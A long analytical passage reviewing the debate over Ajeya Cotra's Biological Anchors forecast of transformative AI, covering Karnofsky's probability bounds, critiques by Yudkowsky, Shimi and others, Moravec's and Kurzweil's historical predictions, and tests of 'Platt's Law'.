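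A lack of data is the most important thing that could hold a project back. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought the treatment of data was the weakest part of the report. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and people had already written an enormous amount of text for it to train on. If that approach reaches a limit, the commenter argued, more computation won't help, and a forecaster would have to estimate what data and training environments AGI needs. Nobody knows what those look like, and the only upper limit the commenter gave for them was the complete history of the earth since life began.

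Another commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one run could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years to collect data and build environments. People also learn from far less data than current models do, so an AGI might not need much. Cotra had already put a 10% chance on none of her anchors being enough. The commenter read about half of that as the chance of a severe data shortage, and pointed out that anyone who disagreed could raise that figure in her spreadsheet.

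The first commenter was not convinced. The commenter argued that researchers naturally work on problems for which data is easy to make, so past successes make the job look easier than it is, and that a human baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Both points are reasonable, but they mainly support allowing for a longer delay. They don't give a reason to discard the calculation, although any figure for the delay would be a guess.

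Cotra was also cautious because she had reached her central estimate by mentally combining "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations", which she said a more careful analysis would handle one at a time. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were on the low side. They gave more weight than she did to the anchors that required less computation, and they found the argument that somebody would discover a less computationally demanding route more convincing.

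Karnofsky explains Cotra's choice partly by what he calls a generic burden of proof. Both think that a claim as big as transformative AI within a few decades needs more support than an ordinary claim, so they set their dates later than the calculation alone suggests. He says he does this more than she does. As he reads her, Cotra thinks her median is probably too late, partly for Yudkowsky's reasons, but then offsets this by adjusting toward a later date.

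The habit is understandable, but neither of them gives a basis for the size of the adjustment. A commenter on the reply also pointed out that the burden reverses when people are deciding what to do, because those who prepare for AI to arrive early are better off even if it comes late, while those who wait may have no time left if it comes early.

### The limits Karnofsky sets

Karnofsky gives a probability for each of three years, together with the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathise with.

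| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three | 90% |

The 2060 figure is Karnofsky's median. By then, on Cotra's projections, somebody could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that need a massive amount of computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky calls this "swimming in compute". He adds that forty years, about the time from the Apple IIe home computer of the early 1980s to his essay, seems a long time to find better algorithms and collect data.

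He would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that degree of surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because of the burden of proof. His median is therefore about eight years later than the 2052 median of Cotra's curve, even though he regards the curve as something like an upper limit on the date. The two are compatible, but his allowance for the burden of proof must move his median later by more than any allowance for routes needing less computing power moves it earlier.

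If the projections hold, by 2100 somebody could carry out as much computation as all animals in history combined. The eighty years until then are also longer than the time since engineers built the first programmable digital computers. Karnofsky says he can't tell a reasonable story in which transformative AI arrives much later than 2100, so he would be significantly surprised if it had not arrived by then.

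He is less sure about 2036. Cotra describes plausible ways there could be enough affordable computation by then, and he thinks she slightly understates them. Profitable AI could attract investment that speeds up improvements in algorithms and chips, making AI more profitable still. But every case he has heard for 2036 depends on several uncertain things going right. Long-horizon training might be necessary, fifteen years might be too short to assemble the data, and he sees no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm in that time.

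A limit on how late AGI can come supports only part of this table. It gives a minimum for each probability, such as 25% by 2060, but no maximum, because a cheaper way to build AGI could appear at any time. Karnofsky bases his maximum of 50% by 2036 on the number of uncertain steps, and his maximum of 75% by 2060 on his feeling that transformative AI isn't imminent. He partly admits this in his reply, saying that Bio Anchors gives people who expect AI sooner for other reasons no positive argument for changing their minds.

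Matthew Barnett, who also writes on AI forecasting, challenged the minimum for 2100. He objected that Cotra assumes the price of computation will halve every two and a half years and doesn't allow for uncertainty about that rate, although the recent figure had been closer to three and a half years. Karnofsky replied on his blog Cold Takes, in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022), that Cotra had also run a conservative version. It used a halving time of three and a half years, limited chips to 10,000 times their efficiency at the time, and made several other assumptions more cautious.

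The weighted average still gave a 50% chance by 2100. Only the evolution anchor gave less, and Karnofsky regards that anchor as a "particularly conservative soft upper bound", meaning an amount of computation that would probably be enough. He concluded that a median after 2100 requires many overly cautious assumptions at once. He also thought that if chips improved slowly, companies would work harder on software and specialised hardware, so a forecaster should not slow one trend without adjusting the others. Hadshar's calculation with the superforecasters' inputs is consistent with his conclusion, but its median of about 2090 is only ten years before 2100.

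### Kokotajlo's version without the anchors

Karnofsky knows several people who expect transformative AI within fifteen years based on their own reading of Bio Anchors. They can reach this conclusion because the crossing model doesn't depend on the six anchors. As his exchange with Shimi showed, Kokotajlo keeps the model but replaces the anchors with his own probabilities for the FLOP that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods.

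Kosoy asked Kokotajlo what such a number could mean, since the methods of 2020 might stop improving at some point, and then no amount of computation would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that she was combining three separate questions: what the number means, how large it is, and whether to trust the neural-network anchors. He thought Cotra's report defined the number clearly enough. He believed 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, while Cotra put the chance at about 50%. He didn't think the anchors deserved much weight.

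The model turns this opinion into a date. With the growth rates from the simplified calculation above, and spending rising by 3% a year after 2040, a requirement of 10^33 FLOP gives a crossing date of about 2041, 10^35 gives 2050, and 10^37 gives 2058. Two people can therefore agree about chips, budgets and algorithms and still be seventeen years apart, and everyone can see that they disagree about the FLOP requirement.

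Yudkowsky had suggested a different repair for people who insist on anchoring to biology, though he called it a clever argument rather than a sound one. He proposed a spectrum from the total computation used by evolution to the computation needed to run a single brain. The discovery of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, had already lowered the requirement about ten orders of magnitude below evolution's total. Further discoveries would bring it closer to the level of a single brain.

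Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already does this, with the lifetime anchor near one end, the evolution anchor at the other, and most of the probability shifting downwards as algorithms improve. He thought the shift should be faster and agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra's median was too late, but he regarded these as adjustments to the model. A forecaster could also add a limit on data supply, or a yearly chance of a paradigm shift. He didn't think objections that could be handled by adjusting the model were a reason to start again.

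This is the most flexible form of the defence, but it gives up the most because it drops the biological argument. Karnofsky can say that 10^41 FLOP should be enough because evolution produced human intelligence with about that much. Kokotajlo has to explain why 10^35 would be enough by describing what people could build with it. He did that in a separate essay, and whether his explanation is convincing has little to do with brains.

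### Shulman's argument from inputs

Defending the report in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman lists three inputs to AI progress: computation, human research effort, and serial time, meaning the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. He would use all three in forecasts, but give computation "pride of place" because it has grown by far the most.

He also thinks computation contributes more to progress than its growth rate suggests. More computation improves performance directly when researchers build larger systems, and indirectly when it lets them run more experiments or tune the part of a chess program that scores positions. Some algorithms also need so much computation that they are useless until somebody can afford to run them. Some of what looks like progress in software is therefore a result of better hardware.

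Computation and research effort have grown at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If they had grown perfectly in step, the trend alone could not separate them. Shulman points to cases where their growth diverged, such as when shrinking transistors stopped making chips faster and cooler as it once had, and when researchers became able to run general programs on graphics processors. There is also data on how well computation and labour predict the results of individual papers. He interprets this evidence, like the experiments with old and new software, as showing that hardware contributed more.

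Christiano had commissioned chess experiments on the same question, and the results appeared in the thread. The experiments compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the much later program Stockfish 8. With Stockfish's software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation than Fritz. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less on computation. Hardware contributed more by this measure, although investment in software had grown much faster.

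But the result depends on the standard of play. Old chess programs gain so little from extra computation that they basically can't reach the 2015 standard, and by that measure software matters far more. Kosoy made a similar point by asking whether any reasonable increase in computation would let the old method of searching through chess moves match AlphaGo, or let a 1960s chatbot match GPT-3.

The AI researcher Mark Xu offered a way to reconcile this with Shulman's view. He suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation over a certain range, then gives steeply diminishing returns. A new algorithm isn't much better than an old one within the old one's small range, but it keeps improving at scales where the old one improves little. Progress then appears to rise steadily with computation, as long as somebody finds the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists.

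Kosoy saw that this would justify treating biological amounts as upper limits. If the brain uses the best algorithm for its amount of computation, people will match it when they have as much computation, and if it uses a worse one, they will match it sooner. She also saw that the argument doesn't apply to Cotra's neural-network anchors. Those anchors extrapolate the training computation of current methods to a model the size of a brain, and on Xu's account current methods may stop being effective before they reach that size. Their successors could need quite different amounts of computation.

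Later work gives Shulman some support. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, so some of the gain credited to software depends on having the hardware. It also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that computation and software have each produced half of recent progress. This is weak evidence against Shulman, because it is a modelling assumption and its definition of software includes data and techniques for using a finished model. Still, it makes a forecast that assumes a single steady rate of software progress look incomplete.

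### Whether evolution's computation is relevant to human research

Adam Shimi answered Karnofsky in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought Karnofsky had assumed what Yudkowsky disputes. Shimi pictures evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. People have insights that let them skip large parts of the space, while evolution makes small changes without foresight, so the paths may not lead towards the same region. The length of one path would then be no guide to the other. In his view, anyone who uses a biological anchor has to show that the two paths are connected closely enough.

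He conceded that an estimate of the computation needed to simulate all of evolution, in enough detail to capture everything relevant, would give an upper limit on the computation needed for AGI, because running the simulation would be a way to get AGI. But he thought the number was too large to help with dates. It was also unknown, because nobody can say how much detail the simulation would need. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts the animals' nervous systems but not their environment.

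Cannell disagreed. Evolution itself would follow a different path if it ran again from slightly different conditions, so he didn't find it surprising that AI research follows a different path from evolution. He thought the important difference was that engineers can study what evolution produced. In his view, deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, explicitly so at DeepMind, and a search that fully reverse-engineers the result of another search reaches the same result by any path. Shimi replied that DeepMind's work depends heavily on human insight and is still very unlike evolution. That seems true, but it doesn't quite address Cannell's argument that the results are related.

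Karnofsky replied that Shimi had concentrated on a minor part of the report. Cotra uses the comparison with evolution mainly as an upper limit, and even the evolution anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, so he didn't accept that the number was too large to matter. He also thought the objection was the wrong kind, because showing that two processes are very different doesn't refute a guess that one will need no more computation than the other did. He acknowledged that the comparisons are loose, involve a lot of guesswork, and depend on some shared intuitions.

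Karnofsky's argument is stronger than Shimi's when applied to evolution's total computation. He guesses that human research would need less computation than evolution did, and people's capacity for insight, which Shimi uses to show that the two processes differ, is a reason to expect this. But the neural-network anchors, which get most of the weight in Cotra's average, are not upper limits of this kind. They take the model's size from the brain and the computation needed for training from machine learning. Nature never trained such a network, so there is no natural total that engineers could be expected to stay below. Those anchors depend on whether the training would work, which Karnofsky's answer to Shimi doesn't address.

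Shimi's last complaint was that the report had not changed his mind at all, because it seemed to need many assumptions to reach a conclusion that wasn't very strong, and he had already revised his expectations when he saw GPT-3. Karnofsky had been writing for people who had not revised theirs and who assumed that transformative AI was nowhere close.

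## Whether the forecasts always pointed twenty to thirty years ahead

Yudkowsky also argues from history in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He claims that people have used the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive since 1988, that this has never worked, and that the predicted date is usually about thirty years away. If he is right, readers have grounds to distrust Cotra's date without working through her model. Karnofsky and Christiano both disputed his account of the record, mostly over Moravec.

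### What Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky says that Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) projected strong AI for about 2010. Christiano thought this was uncharitable and probably a misreading, and Shulman had also complained about it. Christiano quoted the sentence he took to be Yudkowsky's source, which gives dates for hardware. In it, Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10^13 operations per second of a humanlike computer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Christiano understood Moravec to expect transformative effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

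Other commenters went back to Moravec's *Mind Children* and disagreed about its forecast. One took the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 to mean that both intelligent machines and the hardware to run them would arrive by 2028. Another skimmed the book and thought the forty years referred to the computing power of a personal computer, but found Moravec expecting machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. A published summary of the book supports the earlier date, with human equivalence in both reasoning and perception within forty years. So the book seems to put human-level machines somewhere between 2028 and 2038.

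In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) also describes how his expectations changed. He recalls first writing up an estimate in 1974, when he compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, and Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could connect a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could then evolve the algorithms on the growing machine.

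By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for this, so he assumed the level of effort that went into weapons laboratories and moved the date to about twenty years ahead. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely to him. For *Mind Children* he recalculated the brain's speed from the retina, got 10^13, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030. (The price he remembers is ten times the one in the sentence Christiano quoted.)

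Yudkowsky replied to commenters who relied on Moravec's later writing that Moravec may have revised his argument in the ten years between his 1988 book and his 1998 work, as the earlier date came to look less likely. But the 1988 sentence already included the personal computer and the year 2030, and by Moravec's account he had given up on the supercomputer before the book came out. That account is a recollection, though he wrote it six years before 2010, when he had no failed forecast to explain.

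The 2010 reading has some basis. Moravec introduces his list as a history of when he expected human-level robotic intelligence to arrive, then gives dates for hardware. He treated the two as close together, which is the assumption Yudkowsky objects to, but his dates were for cheap hardware.

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less. He also thought AI had disappointed people because its programs had gone decades without gaining computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines and sharing them among more groups. A typical AI program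 therefore still ran at about a million instructions per second, which he thought was roughly enough to match an insect. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

By 1998 Moravec had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 instructions per second. The retina does about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, which makes 10^9 instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. He had previously scaled up by neuron count, but switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. He checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess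 with the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain used its computing power for chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency. This was a generous check, because he had no independent way to measure that efficiency.

By 1998 Moravec expected factory supercomputers, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, to process large training sets. Manufacturers would then copy the results into great numbers of robots. But he gave no separate date for when these supercomputers would be affordable, so his calculation still left out training.

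In 1998, Moravec expected cheap computers to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, but he expected machines to match people at everything much later. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. At the rate of the 1990s, the water would cover the peaks "within another half century". According to the subtitle of his article *Rise of the Robots* (1999), robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), a page he posted from his book *Robot*, he warned that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run, and that a book dated 2008 would surely correct it.

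Yudkowsky credits Moravec with the hardware forecast but dates its success to 2008, which looks too late. Moravec wrote that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. So the supercomputer Moravec forecast arrived about six years early and cost less than the $10 million he predicted.

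### Hardware dates and AGI dates

Yudkowsky's history also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calculated in 2001 that the brain does 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. Kurzweil gave a separate date of 2029 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation, first in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The unnamed person on the internet who added up evolution's computation in about 2006 gave no date for AGI, concluding only that it was not coming any time soon. Karnofsky suspects that this person meant the figure as something like an upper limit.

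| Forecast | Biological figure | Date | What the date is for | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | before 2010 | hardware, in a $10 million supercomputer | up to 22 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | by 2030 | hardware, in a $1,000 computer | up to 42 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | 2028 to 2038 | human-level machines, as commenters read him | 40 to 50 |
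| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 operations per second | 2020s | hardware, in a cheap computer | 22 to 31 |
| Moravec, 1999 | 10^14 operations per second | 2050 | machines that start to rival people | 51 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 operations per second | 2023 | hardware, in a $1,000 computer | 22 |
| Internet poster, about 2006 | 10^43 operations in total | none | AGI "isn't coming any time soon" | none |
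| Cotra's model, 2020 | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP in total | 2052 | an affordable training run | 32 |
| Cotra's own view, 2020 | the same | 2050 | transformative AI | 30 |

The predicted dates for hardware are 22 to 42 years ahead and those for AI are 30 to 51 years ahead, so "a few decades" is a fair description of the group, but "thirty years" fits only some of the forecasts. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gives the distances as 22, 22, 30 and 32 years. These are less alike than they look because the first is the time until Moravec's supercomputer, the second until Kurzweil's cheap computer, the third until superhuman intelligence, and the last until a training run that somebody could afford.

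The third comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who told a NASA audience in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky cites the speech for the thirty-year figure, not for any calculation about the brain, so it is doubtful evidence about forecasts based on the brain's computing power.

Yudkowsky's own early forecast is also hard to classify. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level was 2020. In one passage of the essay he says the biological method "didn't work when a certain teenager tried it", which counts his forecast among the biological ones. In another he recalls wanting to build AI sooner than hardware estimates implied was possible, and a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". He now thinks the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know".

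When hardware dates are separated from AI dates, the record contains fewer failures than Yudkowsky's title implies. The supercomputer Moravec forecast arrived early. When Kurzweil's hardware date passed, $1,000 computers were still well short of his figure. But as of October 2026, none of the years that Moravec, Kurzweil or Cotra gave for AI itself has arrived. Moravec's earliest is 2028 and Kurzweil's is 2029. The 2010 failure that Yudkowsky's history mostly relies on is a failure only if one mistakes a hardware date for an AI date.

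Unlike some forecasts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* distinguished the arrival of sufficient computing power from the arrival of AGI. Written when the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, it used Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of chips, to project when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom described the result as the time until computers have enough "raw power" to match a human intellect, and left open whether the extrapolation was permissible.

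### Platt's Law

Yudkowsky calls the pattern Platt's Law: any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. He attributes it to Charles Platt, who wrote *The Silicon Man* and interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, according to Elon University's collection of predictions about technology. Yudkowsky knew the law from Vinge's speech, but there Vinge credits Platt only with observing that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for the past thirty years. That observation is about how long people have been promising AI, so it would apply equally to a forecaster who had said "ten years" throughout that period.

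Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose "within thirty years" as a joke at his own expense. He thinks another line in the speech represents Vinge's view more fairly. In it, Vinge says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that also has not ended yet.

The law is easy to test if somebody has collected enough forecasts. Plot the year that each person predicted, D, against the year in which they made the prediction, y. If Platt is right, the points lie near the line

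D = y + 30,

which rises by one year for every year that passes. If forecasters were all homing in on the same correct date, the line would be flat. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has published such a plot, and it builds on an earlier collection made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the earlier collection. They found that more than a third of the forecasters put AI about 16 to 25 years ahead, and that experts did not differ noticeably from anyone else.

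Kokotajlo shared the AI Impacts plot in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, and Barnett drew the line for Platt's law on it. Barnett thought the law held up about as well as one could expect of a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed, writing in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that a proper trendline would not be close to Platt's and would predict a date for Bio Anchors more than thirty years out.

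Barnett then fitted an ordinary least-squares line, which minimises the squared distances from the points, and found that Karnofsky was right. But squaring gives a few very distant forecasts a lot of influence, so Barnett tried again without forecasts later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was "super arbitrary". The remaining forecasts seemed to fit Platt's Law tolerably well, with a median of 25 years ahead.

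Excluding forecasts later than 2100 shortens the recent distances most, because a forecaster in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the sample, while one in 2020 could look only 80 years ahead. A commenter who looked at the plot without any such cut saw usable data only from 1994 onwards, with a median nearer 35 years. Moravec also wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers thought fully intelligent machines were centuries away. People with that view probably publish fewer dates, a selection effect that regression can't correct.

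Alexander tried two weaker versions of the law. One is that the average predicted date moves forward by about a year each year, which he found roughly true when he compared 1960 with the present but not obviously true after 1980. The other is that estimates average about thirty years ahead. He found this more or less true in Barnett's second version, but not very damning, because any set of forecasts has some average. Both tests cover AI forecasts in general, and most of the people in the collection did not calculate anything from the brain, so the plot can't show whether brain-compute forecasts are unusually likely to predict arrival a few decades away.

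Forecasts since 2020 fit the law badly. Cotra's own median was 30 years ahead in 2020 and 18 years ahead two years later. In a 2016 survey that Alexander cites, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI experts when AI would outperform people at all tasks. The median answer was 2062, or 46 years ahead. When they asked a similar question in 2022 and 2023, the medians were about 2060 and 2047, or 38 and 24 years ahead. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems outdo the best human AI researchers before the end of 2027.

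These forecasts come from different groups answering somewhat different questions, so one shouldn't fit a trend line through them. But the Grace surveys use much the same method each time, and their median date moved about fifteen years earlier over a seven-year period. Under Platt's Law, it would have moved seven years later.

Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away, and that it will be exactly as informative as the one in 2020. Nobody can check this until at least two years after such an estimate appears. The prediction is also too easy to satisfy, because somebody will nearly always hold the thirty-year view, and one late paper would be weak evidence of what most forecasters believed. A stricter prediction would be that the best-known biological estimate will still put AGI thirty years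 away at that time. Cotra's 2022 revision counts against that version, though her forecast could still turn out to be too early.

### Why the distance might stay the same

If the forecasts had always pointed the same distance ahead, Yudkowsky's explanation would be that "thirty years" sounds reasonable, so forecasters adjust their assumptions until they reach it. In his dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character says the report assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky's character replies that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the model arrive at thirty years so exactly.

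He also shows how someone might arrive at the number without noticing. Humbali, a character he invented to argue for false modesty, says that a wide distribution with a median thirty years out is about as uncertain as anyone can be. In Humbali's view, a later median would amount to declaring that AGI won't come in the next thirty years, and an earlier one that it will, both of which sound overconfident. This reasoning doesn't depend on the current year, so anyone who accepts it will always say "thirty years".

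Alexander uses an example to show how little adjustment it takes to change a forecast. He imagines a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so when they can build a ship as large as the Moon. The biggest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, and the Victorian takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across (Alexander allows him an error of a factor of ten), so ships must double in length 10.8 times. They have lately doubled every 15 years, which would put the first spaceships in about 2020. But the Victorian suspects that the latest ship is an outlier and rounds up to 18 years, which gives 2052, the same year as in Cotra's model. The rounding is easy to defend, and it moves the date by more than thirty years.

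Forecasts from Cotra's model can vary at least as much, since other people's interpretations and inputs have given medians from fifteen years or less to about seventy years ahead. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the inputs determine the answer, but it doesn't show that Cotra chose hers to get a respectable answer. Karnofsky points out that his own median was forty years ahead, and that the report did not move everyone who used it towards the same view.

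Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the anchors covered seventeen orders of magnitude, and this agreement made Alexander nervous. An optimist would say that different methods agree because they all lead to the truth, like the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem. A pessimist would suspect that people had been fudging. But steady exponential growth turns very different guesses into dates within a few decades of each other whether or not anybody is fudging, so the closeness of the dates is poor evidence that any of them is right.

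Another explanation is that forecasters keep replacing a figure that computers have already passed. In the dialogue, the 2006 poster replaces Moravec's figure with the total computation done by evolution, and the Open Philanthropy character replaces that with the computation needed to train a neural network. Each is confident of having fixed the last person's mistake, and Yudkowsky's character replies each time that the last person thought so too.

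Moravec also raised his own estimate of the brain's computing power, from 10^12 to 10^13 and then to 10^14 operations per second. The second increase should have delayed his forecast date, but computing prices had started to fall faster, so the date stayed at about 2030. Cotra's economic argument makes this kind of revision an explicit step by moving probability away from amounts of computation that researchers had already used.

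Forecasters can reason well and still always predict AGI the same number of years ahead. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years. If a year passes without AGI, the chance for the next thirty years is still 50%, so a forecaster who knows this will correctly give a median thirty years ahead every time. The chance of seeing no AGI between 1988 and 2020 would be 48%, so it would not be strange for a long run of median dates to pass without it.

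Yudkowsky could accept this example. A forecaster in that position reports a fixed rate, and no amount of work on synapses would improve the predicted date. A brain-compute forecaster claims to know more, because computation grows every year and should close the gap. That claim would look empty if the anchors rose as fast as computing power, but they have not always risen. The 10^43 operations of 2006 are more than any of the median requirements Cotra used in 2020, and nobody in this literature has a biological quantity larger than evolution's to use as the next anchor.

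"A few decades" may also have been roughly the right answer all along. Karnofsky argues this, as a softer and fairer version of Platt's Law. Given his median of 2060, a forecast of "a few decades" made at any point in the last few decades was a good one, and it looks better still given Yudkowsky's earlier dates. A forecast of thirty years cannot have been equally good in 1960 and in 2020, but the explanation could hold reasonably well for the brain-compute forecasts, because the first influential one dates from 1988.

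### Compared with what?

Karnofsky defends Moravec in particular, rejecting the suggestion that Open Philanthropy regards the 1988 forecast as foolish. He says that if he or Cotra had talked to Moravec in 1990, they would have given a somewhat later date than Moravec did, but only because of their usual burden of proof. He is not ashamed to be grouped with Moravec, whose prediction he calls impressively good for one made decades ahead about a technology that nobody had a plan for building.

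He compares Moravec's forecast with what most people thought, that AI was nowhere close and they could ignore it. He accepts Yudkowsky's reading of the date for the sake of argument, and takes Moravec to have predicted AGI for 2010 to 2020. He infers from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median lies between 2025 and 2040. If that proves correct, he thinks Moravec did well enough that people should take his reasoning somewhat more seriously, in case it was more than luck.

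The defence is stronger if Moravec's date is 2028 or later. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, that will be 37 to 52 years after *Mind Children* was published, a range that includes the book's forecast of 40 to 50 years. If it arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's median estimate, Moravec's 2028 will have been 32 years early. That would be a large error, but the "few centuries" that other researchers offered him would have been further off.

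Christiano wrote that anyone who says a forecasting method has never worked has to compare it with another method, and that Yudkowsky had not. As far as Christiano could tell, forecasts like biological anchors had done relatively well against the alternatives. He thought the essay's arguments about method might be sound whatever the forecasts' track record, but in that case the title was "mostly misleading clickbait". He also found Moravec's 1988 view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later.

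Oliver Habryka replied that the essay tries to point towards another way of forecasting but doesn't fully succeed. He said the good forecasters he had talked to did complicated things they couldn't easily explain, and their criticisms were useful even when they had no complete alternative. Christiano accepted that people may prefer something they cannot describe precisely. But he objected to the phrase "never works" because it is a claim about the past, which needs evidence of how this method and others performed.

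Moravec describes a different view from the early 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers, which did about a million operations per second, were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec says this was the orthodox view, and that his colleagues found his own estimate horribly pessimistic.

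McCarthy and Yudkowsky both think that knowledge determines when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which may be possible in principle. But for a forecaster in 1974, their view was a much worse guide than Moravec's, because nearly everything that later made AI work needed vastly more computation than McCarthy's machines had. Moravec was right that AI would improve as researchers got faster computers. His example does not show that an estimate of the brain's computing power can predict the year AGI arrives, but it is a fair answer to Christiano's question, and it favours the method Yudkowsky attacks.

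### How much the record matters

Yudkowsky treats earlier failures as a cause for "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism". When the 2006 poster asks Yudkowsky's character to judge the new argument on its merits, the character agrees that nobody should hold an old argument's failure against a new one forever. Yudkowsky thinks skepticism applies here because the new forecasters are repeating the old mistake. But a reader has to accept his argument about method already to know that it is the same mistake, so the history adds little whether or not the reader accepts that argument.

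Commenters disagreed about whether Platt's Law mattered at all. Kokotajlo thought it was a "big crux", meaning a point that would change people's minds if it went the other way. He read the essay as arguing that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce almost any date, and that bias had pushed the result to thirty years. If most forecasts had come out at ten or sixty years, there would be less reason to suspect bias.

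Shimi strongly disagreed. He called the thirty-year pattern probably the least important topic in the essay, and said that none of the real arguments would change if nobody had ever predicted AGI in thirty years. Platt's name appears only six times in about 20,000 words. Yudkowsky also has the Open Philanthropy character rebuke his own character for the joke about the adjustable parameter, which suggested to Shimi that it was only a joke. Shimi thought that basing an argument on a surface resemblance between numbers would contradict everything Yudkowsky has written about reasoning from underlying causes.

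Shimi is right about the central argument, because whether anyone can estimate the compute needed for AGI doesn't depend on how far ahead people usually guess. But Kokotajlo had grounds for his reading. Yudkowsky writes that part of his "actual sense of indignation" came from seeing that thirty years still sounded reasonable to people in 2020, just as it had in the 1980s. The law is his reason for thinking the report's date was an artefact, so a reader who rejects it loses that reason, even if the rest of the essay stands.

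The Open Philanthropy character also argues that its method would have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years. If so, the line on Barnett's plot would be flat for this method, and the match with Platt's Law in 2020 would be a coincidence. Yudkowsky replies that with hindsight one can look over a thousand trends and choose the rules that would have worked. He says he was there at the time and does not recall anybody predicting the shape of AI in 2020 in advance. Moravec's estimates are a small test of this, because he published them as he went. His date for cheap hardware moved little in ten years, from 2020 or 2030 in the 1980s to about 2030 in the late 1990s. His dates from the 1970s were far earlier, and he moved them because nobody was going to spend the money. Cotra later had to forecast spending as well.

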